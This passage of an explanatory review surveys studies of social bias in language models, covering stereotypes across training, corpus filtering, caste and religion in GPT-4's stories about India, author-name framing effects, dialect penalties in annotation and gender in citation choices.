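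The model also attributed items from well-documented cultures to other cultures. For instance, it described South Koreans wearing kimonos, which MEMOED had classified as memorised for Japan. The more Dolma documents there were about a culture's food or clothing, the more often its items appeared in responses about other cultures, with correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing. Some of these attributions are correct. MEMOED handles shared traditions badly because it looks for one culture that stands far above the rest. It assigned biryani to India and the hijab to Iran, then counted biryani in Pakistan and hijabs in Saudi Arabia as borrowings, although both are common there.

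Li and colleagues show that representational bias can arise without hostile text. A culture can lose its distinctive features in a model's output because the corpus rarely mentions it. Their evidence is correlational and comes from one family of models. They did not add documents about a rarely mentioned culture and retrain the model to see whether that culture's clothes then appeared in its output.

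### When stereotypes appear in training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive study of timing, tested more than 780 checkpoints on two sets of sentence pairs. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. StereoSet usually keeps the group and changes the trait. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, adjusted for length, so 50% is meant to indicate no preference.

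The smallest OLMo 2 model scored 46.1% on CrowS-Pairs before training. In the first and longest training stage, the model learns to predict ordinary text. The score rose most sharply early in this stage, reaching 58.1% after about 7% of it, and was 59.7% by the end. It was still 59.7% after all the tuning.

The starting scores show a weakness in the test. An untrained network contains random numbers and can't hold any stereotypes, yet it scored 57% on the pairs about gender and 21% on those about religion. It gives every token roughly the same probability, so its score depends on how the sentences break into tokens. By the end of the stage, the religion score had roughly doubled to 43%, a shift toward stereotypes even though a score below 50% would suggest that the model resists them. Changes during training are therefore more informative than the distance from 50%, although some of the change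 may reflect the model learning which words are common.

To connect the scores with the corpus, Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly each group word goes with each trait word in a sample of the training text. They used pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂ (how often two words occur near each other ÷ how often they would by chance)

For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the PMI of the wording that contradicts the stereotype from that of the stereotyped wording. They then checked whether the model's preference was stronger for pairs with a larger difference, after allowing for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained model showed no such relationship. The relationship appeared within the first few thousand training steps, remained through tuning, and held for most types of bias in two families of models trained on different corpora. This is good evidence, though still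 correlational, that individual word associations pass from the training data to the model.

The researchers also tested which parts of the models contribute to the preference for stereotypes. They first ran a sentence normally and recorded the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes. They then added random noise to the group word, which weakened the preference. With the noise still in place, they restored one recorded activation at a time to see which ones brought the preference back. In three families of small models, activations in the same places restored the preference before and after tuning. Activations from the base model also restored it in the tuned model, and vice versa. Tuning changed the strength of the preferences slightly and inconsistently. For stereotypes about professions, the preference rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

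This seems to conflict with the large shift towards women that tuning produced in OLMo's stories, but the tests measure different things. Tuning may change how a model responds to an instruction while barely changing which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability. That would fit Hofmann and colleagues' results on African American English.

### Would a better corpus help?

If models learn stereotypes early and from word patterns, choosing a better corpus seems like the obvious remedy. Yahia and colleagues examined this with DataDecide, a set of models with the same design and amount of training but different data. They compared one-billion-parameter models trained on 25 data recipes. The table gives the scores for nine of these recipes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

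| Training data | CrowS-Pairs, % | StereoSet, % |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2 (53.8–58.5) | 61.0 (58.9–63.1) |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3 (53.9–58.7) | 60.4 (58.3–62.5) |
| C4 | 58.2 (55.8–60.5) | 60.7 (58.6–62.8) |
| FineWeb-Edu | 57.2 (54.8–59.5) | 61.4 (59.3–63.5) |
| Falcon | 58.3 (55.9–60.6) | 61.6 (59.5–63.7) |
| Falcon + Common Crawl | 56.1 (53.7–58.4) | 61.7 (59.6–63.8) |
| The same, best 10% by a quality filter | 59.8 (57.4–62.1) | 63.7 (61.6–65.7) |
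| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2 (56.8–61.5) | 61.9 (59.9–64.0) |
| The same, best 3% by an educational filter | 52.0 (49.6–54.4) | 60.0 (57.9–62.1) |

Most of the intervals overlap, so a ranking of corpora based on these scores would be unreliable. Removing Reddit, which many people would expect to be a major source of prejudice, changed the overall scores by less than a point. The overlap does not prove that two corpora are equivalent, however. Every model was tested on the same sentences, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive to differences between them.

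The intervals also leave out chance in training, which starts from random numbers and takes the documents in a random order. They reflect only the limited number of test sentences. Yahia and colleagues measured the effect of chance with ten smaller models trained on the same corpus. Their scores ranged over 3.9 points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.9 on StereoSet, compared with 7.8 and 4.3 across the 25 recipes. So chance alone produced a spread half as large as the one between corpora on the first test, and two-thirds as large on the second. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it matters because each recipe was tested with only one random start.

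Keeping only the most educational 3% of DCLM-Baseline lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0%, and the uncertainty intervals don't overlap. On StereoSet, the same model's score fell by only 2 points, well within the uncertainty. A model trained mainly on educational pages may also be worse at judging the everyday sentences in CrowS-Pairs, which would lower its score without making it fairer. Quality filtering has no consistent effect. Keeping the best 10% of pages with the same type of filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

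The corpora that developers use therefore provide little evidence that a better corpus fixes the problem. A corpus built specifically to balance how it portrays groups might do better, but none of the 25 recipes tried this.

These results may also help explain why many companies' models share stereotypes, as Le Jeune and colleagues found when 23 models wrote stories. Popular corpora overlap heavily. *Apertus* (2025), which documents an open multilingual model, describes its English web datasets as partially overlapping subsets of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Yet even recipes with different sources gave models similar profiles across types of bias. Two companies could train on different documents and still end up with the same stereotype if English-language web pages in general contain it. Some of the similarity also comes from the tests, as the untrained network's scores show.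 Shared data are a likely explanation for shared stereotypes, but the commercial corpora remain closed, and nobody has traced a stereotype across the 23 models to its source.

### How pages get into a corpus

Common Crawl contains far more advertising, spam and abuse than developers want, so they filter it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports and found several main methods. A blocklist removes text that contains forbidden words. A toxicity classifier, a program trained on examples of abuse, scores each text for toxicity. A quality filter compares pages with a model collection, such as Wikipedia, and discards those that differ too much. GPT-3's developers used one. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, the reports did not mention filtering harmful content.

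The best-known blocklist is the one used to filter C4, a corpus that Google researchers built in 2019 and 2020. Filtering by a word list can't separate pages that use a word as a slur from pages by the people it targets, who may use the word for themselves. Dodge and colleagues examined C4 in 2021 and, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's summary, found that its filtering coincided with a loss of terms for groups that face discrimination.

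Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on samples from the August 2024 Common Crawl. They identified people with Wikipedia pages, grouped them by gender and origin, and measured how much of the text mentioning each group each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
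|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The blocklist removed text about women at almost twice the rate for men. The researchers conclude that filtering affects women most, but in their figures the two quality filters, which remove far more text, affect men more. Before filtering, women made up about 21.5% of the mentions. By a rough calculation from the table, the blocklist would reduce this to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based filter would raise it to 24.7%. The filters' effects are much smaller than the original imbalance, in which Western men accounted for two-thirds of all mentions.

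The experiment covers text about famous people, so it can't show what happens to writing by ordinary members of a minority, for example in a dialect that is rare in a quality filter's training data. It also has no categories for religion or caste.

Since then, developers have increasingly used language models to judge text quality. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 rated sample pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to reproduce the ratings. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that the 1.3 trillion tokens that passed this filter lean towards educational material, that the rival corpus DCLM keeps more conversational text, and that mixing the two gave good results. *Apertus* does not apply its toxicity filter to the educational datasets because it considers them sufficiently filtered already.

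Such a classifier depends on its examples of good and bad text. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), the good examples include exam questions, conversations with GPT-4 and other synthetic data. The bad examples are a random sample of the web, which the researchers assume to be mostly boilerplate, informal prose or noise. The filter would be more likely to remove text from a community that writes mainly in informal posts, even though it contains no list of forbidden words and nobody intended to exclude anyone.

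English standards can also spread to other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that filtering data with a classifier trained only on English examples improved models trained on English and 20 other languages, compared with using data the classifier had not filtered. This gives developers an easy way to improve a model, but performance tests don't show whether the discarded pages come disproportionately from particular groups.

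### The question developers still can't answer

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that research on bias lacks studies that quantitatively connect data and models through the whole process, from the corpus to the tuned model. For example, a developer might want an image generator to draw women in each profession at the rate found in American labour statistics. Matching that rate in the training pictures doesn't work, because models change the proportions they learn, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that gives the desired result.

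The OLMo studies partly address this complaint. Thaler and colleagues followed one bias from the corpus through two rounds of tuning, measuring it at each stage. But these after-the-fact measurements don't show what would have happened with different data. Answering the developer's question would require training the same model several times, changing the share of women in the data each time, and repeating the tuning for each version. That is expensive for a large model, but the DataDecide and Pythia experiments show that it is feasible for small ones.

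## Caste and religion in GPT-4's stories about India

Because GPT-4's training data are secret, *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's output with India's population.

Caste is a hereditary ranking that divides Indian society into thousands of groups, traditionally by occupation. For affirmative action, the government sorts people into four categories. The Scheduled Castes are mostly Dalits, whom higher castes once called "untouchable". The Scheduled Tribes are indigenous peoples outside the caste system. The Other Backward Classes are castes in the middle of the ranking that remain disadvantaged. Everyone else, including the Brahmins at the top, belongs to the General castes.

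The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, in English, for 500-word stories about birth, wedding and death rituals in the states of Rajasthan, Odisha, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. These rituals differ by religion and caste, so a story about one usually reveals the participants' religion and caste. In half of the prompts, the researchers also asked the model to mention the main participants' caste where relevant. They used those stories to measure caste and the rest to measure religion.

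Each prompt came in three versions. The baseline version asked for a story without showing the model its earlier ones. The other two included the stories the model had already written and asked for either "another story" or "a different story". Neither asked the model to vary caste or religion, because it would then have just followed the instruction. The model wrote 100 stories for every combination, 7,200 in total.

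The researchers coded the stories by hand, labeling a story Muslim if it mentioned a mosque, for example, or Hindu if it mentioned Vedic chants. They looked up each caste in government lists and compared the results with population shares from the 2011 census.

### Who appears in the stories

The table shows the General castes' share of the population and of the stories from the baseline prompt.

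| State | Population | Births | Deaths | Weddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 27% | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| Odisha | 15% | 50% | 39% | 51% |
| Tamil Nadu | 5% | 52% | 28% | 54% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 20% | 76% | 77% | 84% |

GPT-4's stories overrepresented the General castes in every state and for every ritual. In Uttar Pradesh, these castes' share of the stories exceeded their share of the population by 57 percentage points for deaths and 64 for weddings. For births, the paper's text gives an excess of 54 points, but its chart shows 76% of stories against 20% of the population, a difference of 56. The population shares for Uttar Pradesh add up to only 91%, but even if the missing 9 points all belonged to the General castes, the excess for births would still be 47 points. With 100 stories per combination, chance could move a share by about 10 points either way, too little to explain these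 gaps.

The stories were even more one-sided on religion. Muslims make up 19% of Uttar Pradesh's population, but 98% of the baseline birth and death stories set there were Hindu, as were 100% of the wedding stories. When the researchers asked for "a different story", all three figures were 100%. Across the three rituals and three versions of the prompt, Muslims appeared in just over 1% of the state's stories on average.

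### Asking for another story

Asking GPT-4 for variety changed the castes in its stories much more than the religion, but the effect was unpredictable. In birth stories from Uttar Pradesh, the General castes' share fell from 76% to only 73% when the prompt asked for "another story" and to 65% when it asked for "a different story". In death stories from the same state, either request lowered the share from 77% to 23%, close to the true share of 20%.

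In Rajasthan and Odisha, the model often overcorrected. When the prompt asked for "another story", the General castes' share of Rajasthan's death stories fell from 78% to 7%, well below their 27% of the population. The shift was largest in Odisha's death stories. The Scheduled Tribes are 22% of that state's population, but they accounted for 70% of its death stories when the prompt asked for "a different story". The matching stories about religion went from one nearly uniform set to another, with 97% now outside both Hinduism and Islam. Many of these described a ritual as "tribal" without naming a tribe.

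These results are less certain than the baseline ones. The model's earlier stories were in its context when it wrote each new one, so each story depended on those before it, but the paper's significance test assumes that all 100 are independent. One early story about a tribal funeral could have led to dozens of similar ones, and a second run might have produced different results.

The model also made up castes. In stories about Odisha, 18.2% of caste names appeared in neither the government lists nor a web search, compared with 2.4% to 4.9% in the other states. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that even official records document minority groups poorly, so a few of these castes may exist.

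A shortage of text about Odisha would be a natural explanation, but *TALES* (2025) suggests that a model can also have learned a fact about a culture and still get it wrong in a story. In the study, 108 annotators from 71 Indian regions marked cultural errors in stories by six models. Errors were more common for lesser-known regions and in Indian languages. Yet when the researchers turned the errors into direct questions, the models answered them with high accuracy.

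### Marriages between castes

Marriages between the General castes, the Other Backward Classes and the Scheduled Castes are rare in India, at 2% to 14% of marriages in these four states. Seth and colleagues expected GPT-4 to underrepresent them, but it did the opposite. They suggest that the model chooses the bride's caste and the groom's caste independently. If *p* is a group's share, the expected rate is then:

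inter-caste rate = sum of *p* × (1 − *p*) over the groups

Each term is the chance that one partner comes from a given group and the other doesn't. The researchers left out the Scheduled Tribes, which makes the shares in Rajasthan about 31%, 48% and 21%. The formula gives 0.31 × 0.69 + 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.21 × 0.79, or 63%.

| State | Real rate | Baseline stories | Formula with census shares | Formula with the stories' own shares |
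|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 2% | 16% | 63% | 19% |
| Odisha | 14% | 45% | 57% | 53% |
| Tamil Nadu | 3% | 39% | 44% | 51% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 9% | 18% | 59% | 25% |

According to the paper, the results largely support this explanation. With census shares, however, the formula gives a rate above the baseline in every state, by 47 points in Rajasthan. The caste shares in the stories make more sense to use, because a model that mostly writes about General castes will often pair two of them by chance. The last column is a rough calculation using those shares, based on the paper's charts, and is within about 12 points of the baseline rate in every state. For the two prompts that asked for variety, the same calculation is within 10 points in all eight cases.

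Independent choice therefore explains the marriages better than the paper's comparison suggests. The model apparently made little use of the strongest rule of caste in real life, that people marry within their own caste. Some stories did have a message, since those from the variety prompts used words such as "acceptance" and "barriers" more often.

### Does the largest group take everything?

Seth and colleagues argue that GPT-4's bias is "winner-take-all", meaning that even a small lead in the training data becomes near-total dominance in the output. They reason that the web contains plenty of text about Indian Muslims, so the near-absence of Muslims from the stories must come from the algorithm. If they are right, adding more text about a minority would achieve little as long as the majority kept its lead.

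A low temperature can have this effect. Before the model picks a word, the program raises each option's probability to the power of 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

new share = share^(1/*T*) ÷ sum of all the shares^(1/*T*)

Suppose the model's first reference to religion has an 80% chance of being Hindu, a 14% chance of being Muslim and a 6% chance of being something else. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2. Squaring the percentages gives 6,400, 196 and 36, and dividing each by their total gives about 96.5%, 3% and 0.5%. At a temperature of 1, the exponent is 1 and the original percentages don't change.

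The researchers used the default temperature of 1, so this setting did not sharpen their results. The paper also cites likelihood maximisation, the principle behind next-word training, as a cause. But as the nurse example showed, that training rewards a model for matching the proportions in its corpus, not for exaggerating them, so either something else sharpened the output or the corpus was already this skewed.

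The caste results suggest that the corpus was skewed toward the General castes. Sharpening can only extend the lead of a group that is already ahead, and the Other Backward Classes are the largest group in all four states. In Uttar Pradesh, sharpening the census shares by squaring and rescaling them would give the Other Backward Classes 76% of the stories and the General castes 12%. In the actual birth stories, the General castes had 76% and the Other Backward Classes had 19%. The General castes must have led before any sharpening, perhaps because they write more of the English text online and appear in more of it. Their lead was much smaller in Tamil Nadu's birth stories, at 52% to 46%.

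Hindu dominance in the stories fits the claim better. But even in a corpus with a lot of text about Muslims, the words "birth ritual" and "Uttar Pradesh" could appear almost entirely with Hindu ceremonies. Only counts from GPT-4's training corpus, like those for OLMo, could settle this.

If sharpening did occur, alignment tuning is a plausible cause. When developers reward a model for high predicted ratings and penalise it for departing from the original model, the mathematically ideal result is:

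tuned probability ∝ original probability × e^(rating ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty and ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose β is 0.1 and stories about Hindus have a predicted rating only 0.2 higher than other stories. The odds that a story is about Hindus then rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the share of such stories goes from 80% to 96.7%. A slight preference among raters for stories that seem familiar would be enough to cause this, even if they didn't dislike stories about Muslims.

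There is little direct evidence that this happened. Some tuned models give nearly uniform answers. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini invent profiles of people from their names. It made 99.8% of 500 men and all 500 women politically liberal, although a far smaller share of Americans are. But the study compared the profiles with the population, not with those from an untuned version of the model, so it can't show whether tuning caused the uniformity.

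The OLMo 3 experiments did make that comparison, but showed no significant loss of variety after tuning. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, also report that instruction tuning reduced bias, while larger models had more of it. However, they measured how favourably models treat named politicians, countries and companies, which is only weak evidence about variety. Running the Indian story prompts on a model before and after tuning would be a more direct test.

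### Caste in later models

GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old. Later audits have tested for caste bias in job applications, matchmaking and pay advice, but have not repeated the story experiment. Researchers at the University of Washington (2024) had already found that seven of eight popular models produced significant amounts of biased text in conversations about race and caste, especially caste.

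Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the names of 50 Indians in each of 128 groups of occupations. Scheduled Caste surnames never exceeded 4% in any broad type of work, and Scheduled Tribe surnames never 1%. These groups make up 17.9% and 15.8% of India's workers, respectively.

Part of this gap may come from the method. Many Indian surnames occur in several castes, and the researchers assigned each surname to its most likely category. If 40% of the people with a surname belonged to the Scheduled Castes and 60% to higher castes, every occurrence counted as higher caste. This winner-take-all measurement would undercount Dalits even in a perfectly representative list of names.

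When the researchers asked for names from all castes, the marginalised groups appeared more often, but mainly in jobs that require little education. They also had the models choose three engineers from 12 CVs, repeating this 1,000 times with names assigned at random. Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe names were on eight of the 12 CVs, but the models chose them only 16% of the time. Qualifications can't explain the result, because the names were assigned at random.

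The skew also appears outside OpenAI's models. *AMBEDKAR* reports that DeepSeek V3 favours Brahmins and Banias, a trading caste, and underrepresents Valmikis and Chamars, two Dalit castes.

In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models judge marriage matches, using 200 real profiles from an Indian marriage website and changing only the person's caste and income. Five models, including GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated each match from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30% higher than matches between castes, and scores generally fell as the castes moved further apart in the hierarchy. For example, GPT-5-nano, rating matches from the viewpoint of a Dalit man, gave Shudra women (from the lowest of the four traditional classes) an average of 5.65 and Brahmin women 4.63. BharatGPT, a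 model built for India, also gave Dalits lower ratings.

The prompt asked for the viewpoint of someone who "comes from a traditional family". Such families often do object to marriages between castes, so a low score may accurately predict their reaction. The score would become discriminatory if a matchmaking service used it to decide which profiles to show. GPT-4 had paired castes almost at random in its stories, so a model may apply the rule against marrying between castes only when the prompt mentions tradition. However, the two experiments used different models.

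*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in these audits. It used 39,150 prompts to ask nine models for advice on salaries, pay rises and freelance prices in India's technology sector. Each comparison changed one fact about a person, such as caste, and measured the gap between the two answers as a percentage of their average. If a model suggested a salary of 900,000 rupees to one person and 1,100,000 to an otherwise identical one, the gap would be 20%.

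The average gap was 20.2%. It was 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 12% for Claude Opus 4.7, 19% for GPT-5.4 and 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. These figures combine caste with religion, region, gender, disability and whether someone lives in a city or a village. For most models, the city or village comparison produced the largest gaps. The measure also doesn't show which group was favoured, so a model whose numbers varied widely with any change in wording would score badly even if it favoured no group.

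For this reason, Nair and colleagues also measured how consistently the models ranked the groups, on a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (the same order every time). Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest gaps but the least consistent rankings. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller gaps and the most consistent rankings, though it scored only 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Its differences are closer to systematic bias, even though each one affects the user less.

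The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) gives examples from Grok, Gemini and Claude. All three suggested upper-caste surnames, and no Dalit ones, for the head of a research lab. Grok suggested "Ramesh Valmiki" for a person doing "manual scavenging", the removal of human waste by hand, which India has outlawed. Valmiki is a surname linked to communities forced into that work. But Grok was also the most likely to keep the word "Dalit" when it polished the biography of someone who had chosen to use it, while Gemini deleted the word from a researcher's introduction. The article gives no counts, so readers can't tell how often any of this happens, and it includes no reply from the three companies.

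## The same text under a different author's name

In the experiment with Indian engineers' CVs, a surname changed how a model judged a person. An author's name can also change how a model judges the same text. This matters because people now use models to mark essays, moderate posts, review research and choose which documents to base an answer on.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and the French model Mistral Large. Each model first wrote 50 short statements about "the right position to hold" on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, climate policy and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements on a scale from 0 to 1.

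They rated every statement ten times. One prompt named no author, which is the blind condition. The others gave the author as "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name. Most of these attributions were false, since models had written all the statements. The researchers measured the effect of each one by subtraction:

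effect of a label = average rating with the label − average rating in the blind condition

Because the texts are identical, a gap between the ratings of a "Chinese" and a "French" version can't be due to differences in content. The gap could still be a penalty for one or a bonus for the other. Comparing both ratings with the blind rating, given when no author is named, shows whether the attribution lowered one or raised the other.

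When the models weren't told who wrote a statement, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. This gives little support to the popular idea that each country's models promote its ideology. The main exception was Taiwan, where DeepSeek's blind agreement with Grok's statements was only 56%.

### "A person from China"

When the prompt named "a person from China" as the author, agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek, by 6.18 percentage points across all topics. On three geopolitical topics (Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza), the average changes were much larger for two of the models.

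| Model | Change in agreement on geopolitics, in points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.43 |
| Grok 2 | −14.22 |
| Mistral Large | −4.51 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.64 |

DeepSeek's results differed greatly between the three topics. Its agreement fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine but rose by 1.17 on Gaza. Each topic had the same number of statements, so its average of −24.43 implies a drop of about 51 points on Taiwan. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the effect on Ukraine was only slightly weaker than on Taiwan, and one of the figures may be mislabelled. The University of Zurich's announcement of the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, reports a drop of "up to 75 percent" on topics like Taiwan.

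The models' written reasons suggest how this happens. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95%, but at 0% when the author came from the United States, explaining that the proposal didn't match the American system.

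Germani and Spitale conclude that the models infer what someone from a country is expected to believe and then judge the text from that position. They don't consider this xenophobia, but it is still a stereotype, because the model relies on the expected view even when the author's own statement is evidence against it. Under this explanation, a Chinese dissident would get the worst ratings, and the label might raise the ratings of a Chinese author who repeated the government's position. The experiment is poorly suited to testing the second prediction because even DeepSeek's statements often departed from Chinese policy, and blind ratings were so close to 100% that a label had little room to raise them.

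Another possible cause is that developers tuned DeepSeek to follow official positions whenever China comes up. When the prompt said that DeepSeek itself had written two of Grok's statements supporting Taiwanese independence, its agreement with them fell from 50% to 0%, and its reasoning weighed the quality of the argument against the Chinese government's view. Neither explanation easily accounts for the smaller drops in agreement on public health.

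Labelling a text as machine-written had much less effect here, lowering agreement by less than one point in three models and slightly raising it in o3-mini. The effect can be far larger in literary judgements. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models choosing between texts picked the AI-written one 25.8 percentage points more often when it was falsely labelled as human-written than when it was labelled correctly. A forced choice exaggerates small preferences because a slight advantage can decide the outcome.

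### A check on newer models

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. He gave each of four unpublished texts of his own six file names, such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Chen", and asked the models to mark the quality of the writing out of ten. Each model marked every version 152 times.

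On average, Claude and Gemini scored a text 0.05 points lower when its author was named "Chen" rather than "Sergey", and GPT scored the two the same. An audit that reported only these averages would miss larger differences in opposite directions. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for an answer to an economics exam question and 0.35 less for a chapter of a popular book.

This doesn't show that the newer models are free of the bias that Germani and Spitale found. A surname in a file name is a weaker signal than "a person from China", and marking a text for its writing is less likely to involve assumptions about what its author believes. Four texts are also too few to show for which kinds of writing the name "Chen" raises or lowers the mark.

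### Labelling people from their names and their dialect

Researchers and companies also use models to annotate large numbers of texts with labels such as "toxic" or "professional". Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collected more than 4 million such judgements from 19 models. Most came from an experiment with short self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm {NAME}. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the speaker, and Törnberg compared the share of "yes" answers for white-associated names with the share for names associated with Black, Arab, Asian and Hispanic people.

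Eighteen of the 19 models labelled people with Black-associated names as aggressive more often, but the average gap was only 1.2 percentage points and was statistically significant in only one model. That much agreement would be very unlikely if each model were independent and equally likely to lean either way. However, models with similar training data aren't independent, and Törnberg tested 156 combinations of group and question, which raises the odds of finding such agreement by chance. The agreement is still good evidence of a small bias, but not of a large one in any single model. The evidence is stronger for self-discipline, where the gap was 6 percentage points against Black-associated names and was significant in seven models.

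Muslim names had made InstructGPT's stories more violent, but in this test 18 models labelled people with Arab names as angry less often than people with white names.

The usual pattern reversed when the models judged whether people were hireable. All 19 models were more likely to call people with Arab names hireable, by 7.6 points on average, and the difference was significant in 12 of them. All 19 also favoured Black names, by 3.1 points on average, though not significantly in any single model. Hispanic names had no advantage. When researchers send employers identical CVs under different names, those with minority names typically get fewer replies, so the models are not simply reproducing that prejudice.

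Törnberg suggests that tuning has overcorrected. Comparing "Emily" with "Lakisha" on the same CV is a famous and easy test of discrimination, so developers have a strong reason to train models to pass it. GPT-3.5's higher loan approvals for Muslims also fit this explanation. So does the Indian CV experiment, where GPT models still passed over candidates with Dalit surnames, a bias that an American developer would be less likely to check for. But Törnberg didn't test any model before and after tuning, so overcorrection remains an inference.

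A second experiment signalled race through dialect. Törnberg wrote each text in both Standard American English and African American English, keeping the content and any names the same. The table compares the two signals, in percentage points averaged over the 19 models.

| Label | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
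| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

The penalties for dialect are much larger, and the effect on hireability reverses. Hofmann and colleagues found the same pattern, which now appears in models from nine organisations. Some of the gap in "professional tone" may accurately predict how employers would react, since many expect Standard English. That can't justify the toxicity labels, which 18 of 19 models attached to the dialect more often, by 9.1 points on average, although both versions of the messages made the same complaints.

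The materials have weaknesses. Törnberg produced the dialect texts by applying a list of grammatical features wherever they fitted, so the texts may contain more dialect features than ordinary writing. A partly automatic process selected the names and classed Rajesh, Alain and Arlene as Arab. The introductions contain almost no information about each person besides the name, which would probably have less influence in a full CV.

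### How a label carries bias into other data

A biased label can affect more people than a biased answer to one reader in a chat, because it can become part of a dataset, where it looks like a measurement. Suppose a company has a model label posts as toxic, then uses the labels to train a filter that costs less to run. If the model marks 10% of posts in Standard English and 19% of equivalent posts in African American English, the filter can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity. It will keep removing those posts after the company has stopped using the original model.

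The same thing can happen to a training corpus. Developers already use models' ratings to decide which web pages to keep, as they did for FineWeb-Edu. In a hypothetical corpus, 5% of the texts are in African American English, and a filter keeps only texts labeled as written by an "educated speaker". If 90% of the Standard English texts pass and the pass rate for the dialect texts is 68.8 percentage points lower, the gap in Törnberg's experiment, the dialect's share falls to about 1.2%. Real quality filters use different criteria, so the actual loss could be much smaller. Törnberg did not train any models on the labels.

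The usual safeguard is to compare a small sample of the model's labels with human ones. In a sample of 500 texts with the same 5% share, only 25 would be in the dialect. An extra 9.1 points of toxicity would mean two or three wrong labels among them, and the model would still pass most checks of overall accuracy. Social scientists who use a model to measure anger in different communities' posts may also publish a difference that the model created.

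### Whom a model chooses to cite

Researchers also ask models to find literature, and citations affect who gets jobs and grants. He (2026), in *Who Gets Cited?*, took 660 research articles from 22 fields and gave four models each article's title and abstract, together with 20 to 48 works it had really cited. The models had to pick the most relevant ones, usually ten. He replaced the authors' names with invented English ones, making each work's authors either all men or all women, and rotated the names so that every work appeared under both. The measure was:

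selection difference = (men's selection rate − women's selection rate) ÷ (men's rate + women's rate)

A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the model chose only men. When each gender in turn was the minority in the list, GPT-4o scored 0.042, so a work was roughly 9% more likely to be selected under men's names. GPT-4o favoured men even in lists where most authors were women. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku favoured whichever gender was in the majority. For Sonnet, the majority's advantage was about 4%, whether men or women were the majority.

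These effects are small. In a list that is 80% male, a 4% advantage would raise men's share of the selected works to only 80.6%. Every candidate was also a work that the article had cited, so many choices must have been close, and names matter most in close choices. No model showed a significant preference when the list was half men and half women, which is the strangest result because a general preference for male authors should have appeared there too. The balanced lists needed fewer runs per article, so the experiment may have missed a weak effect, but He offers no explanation.

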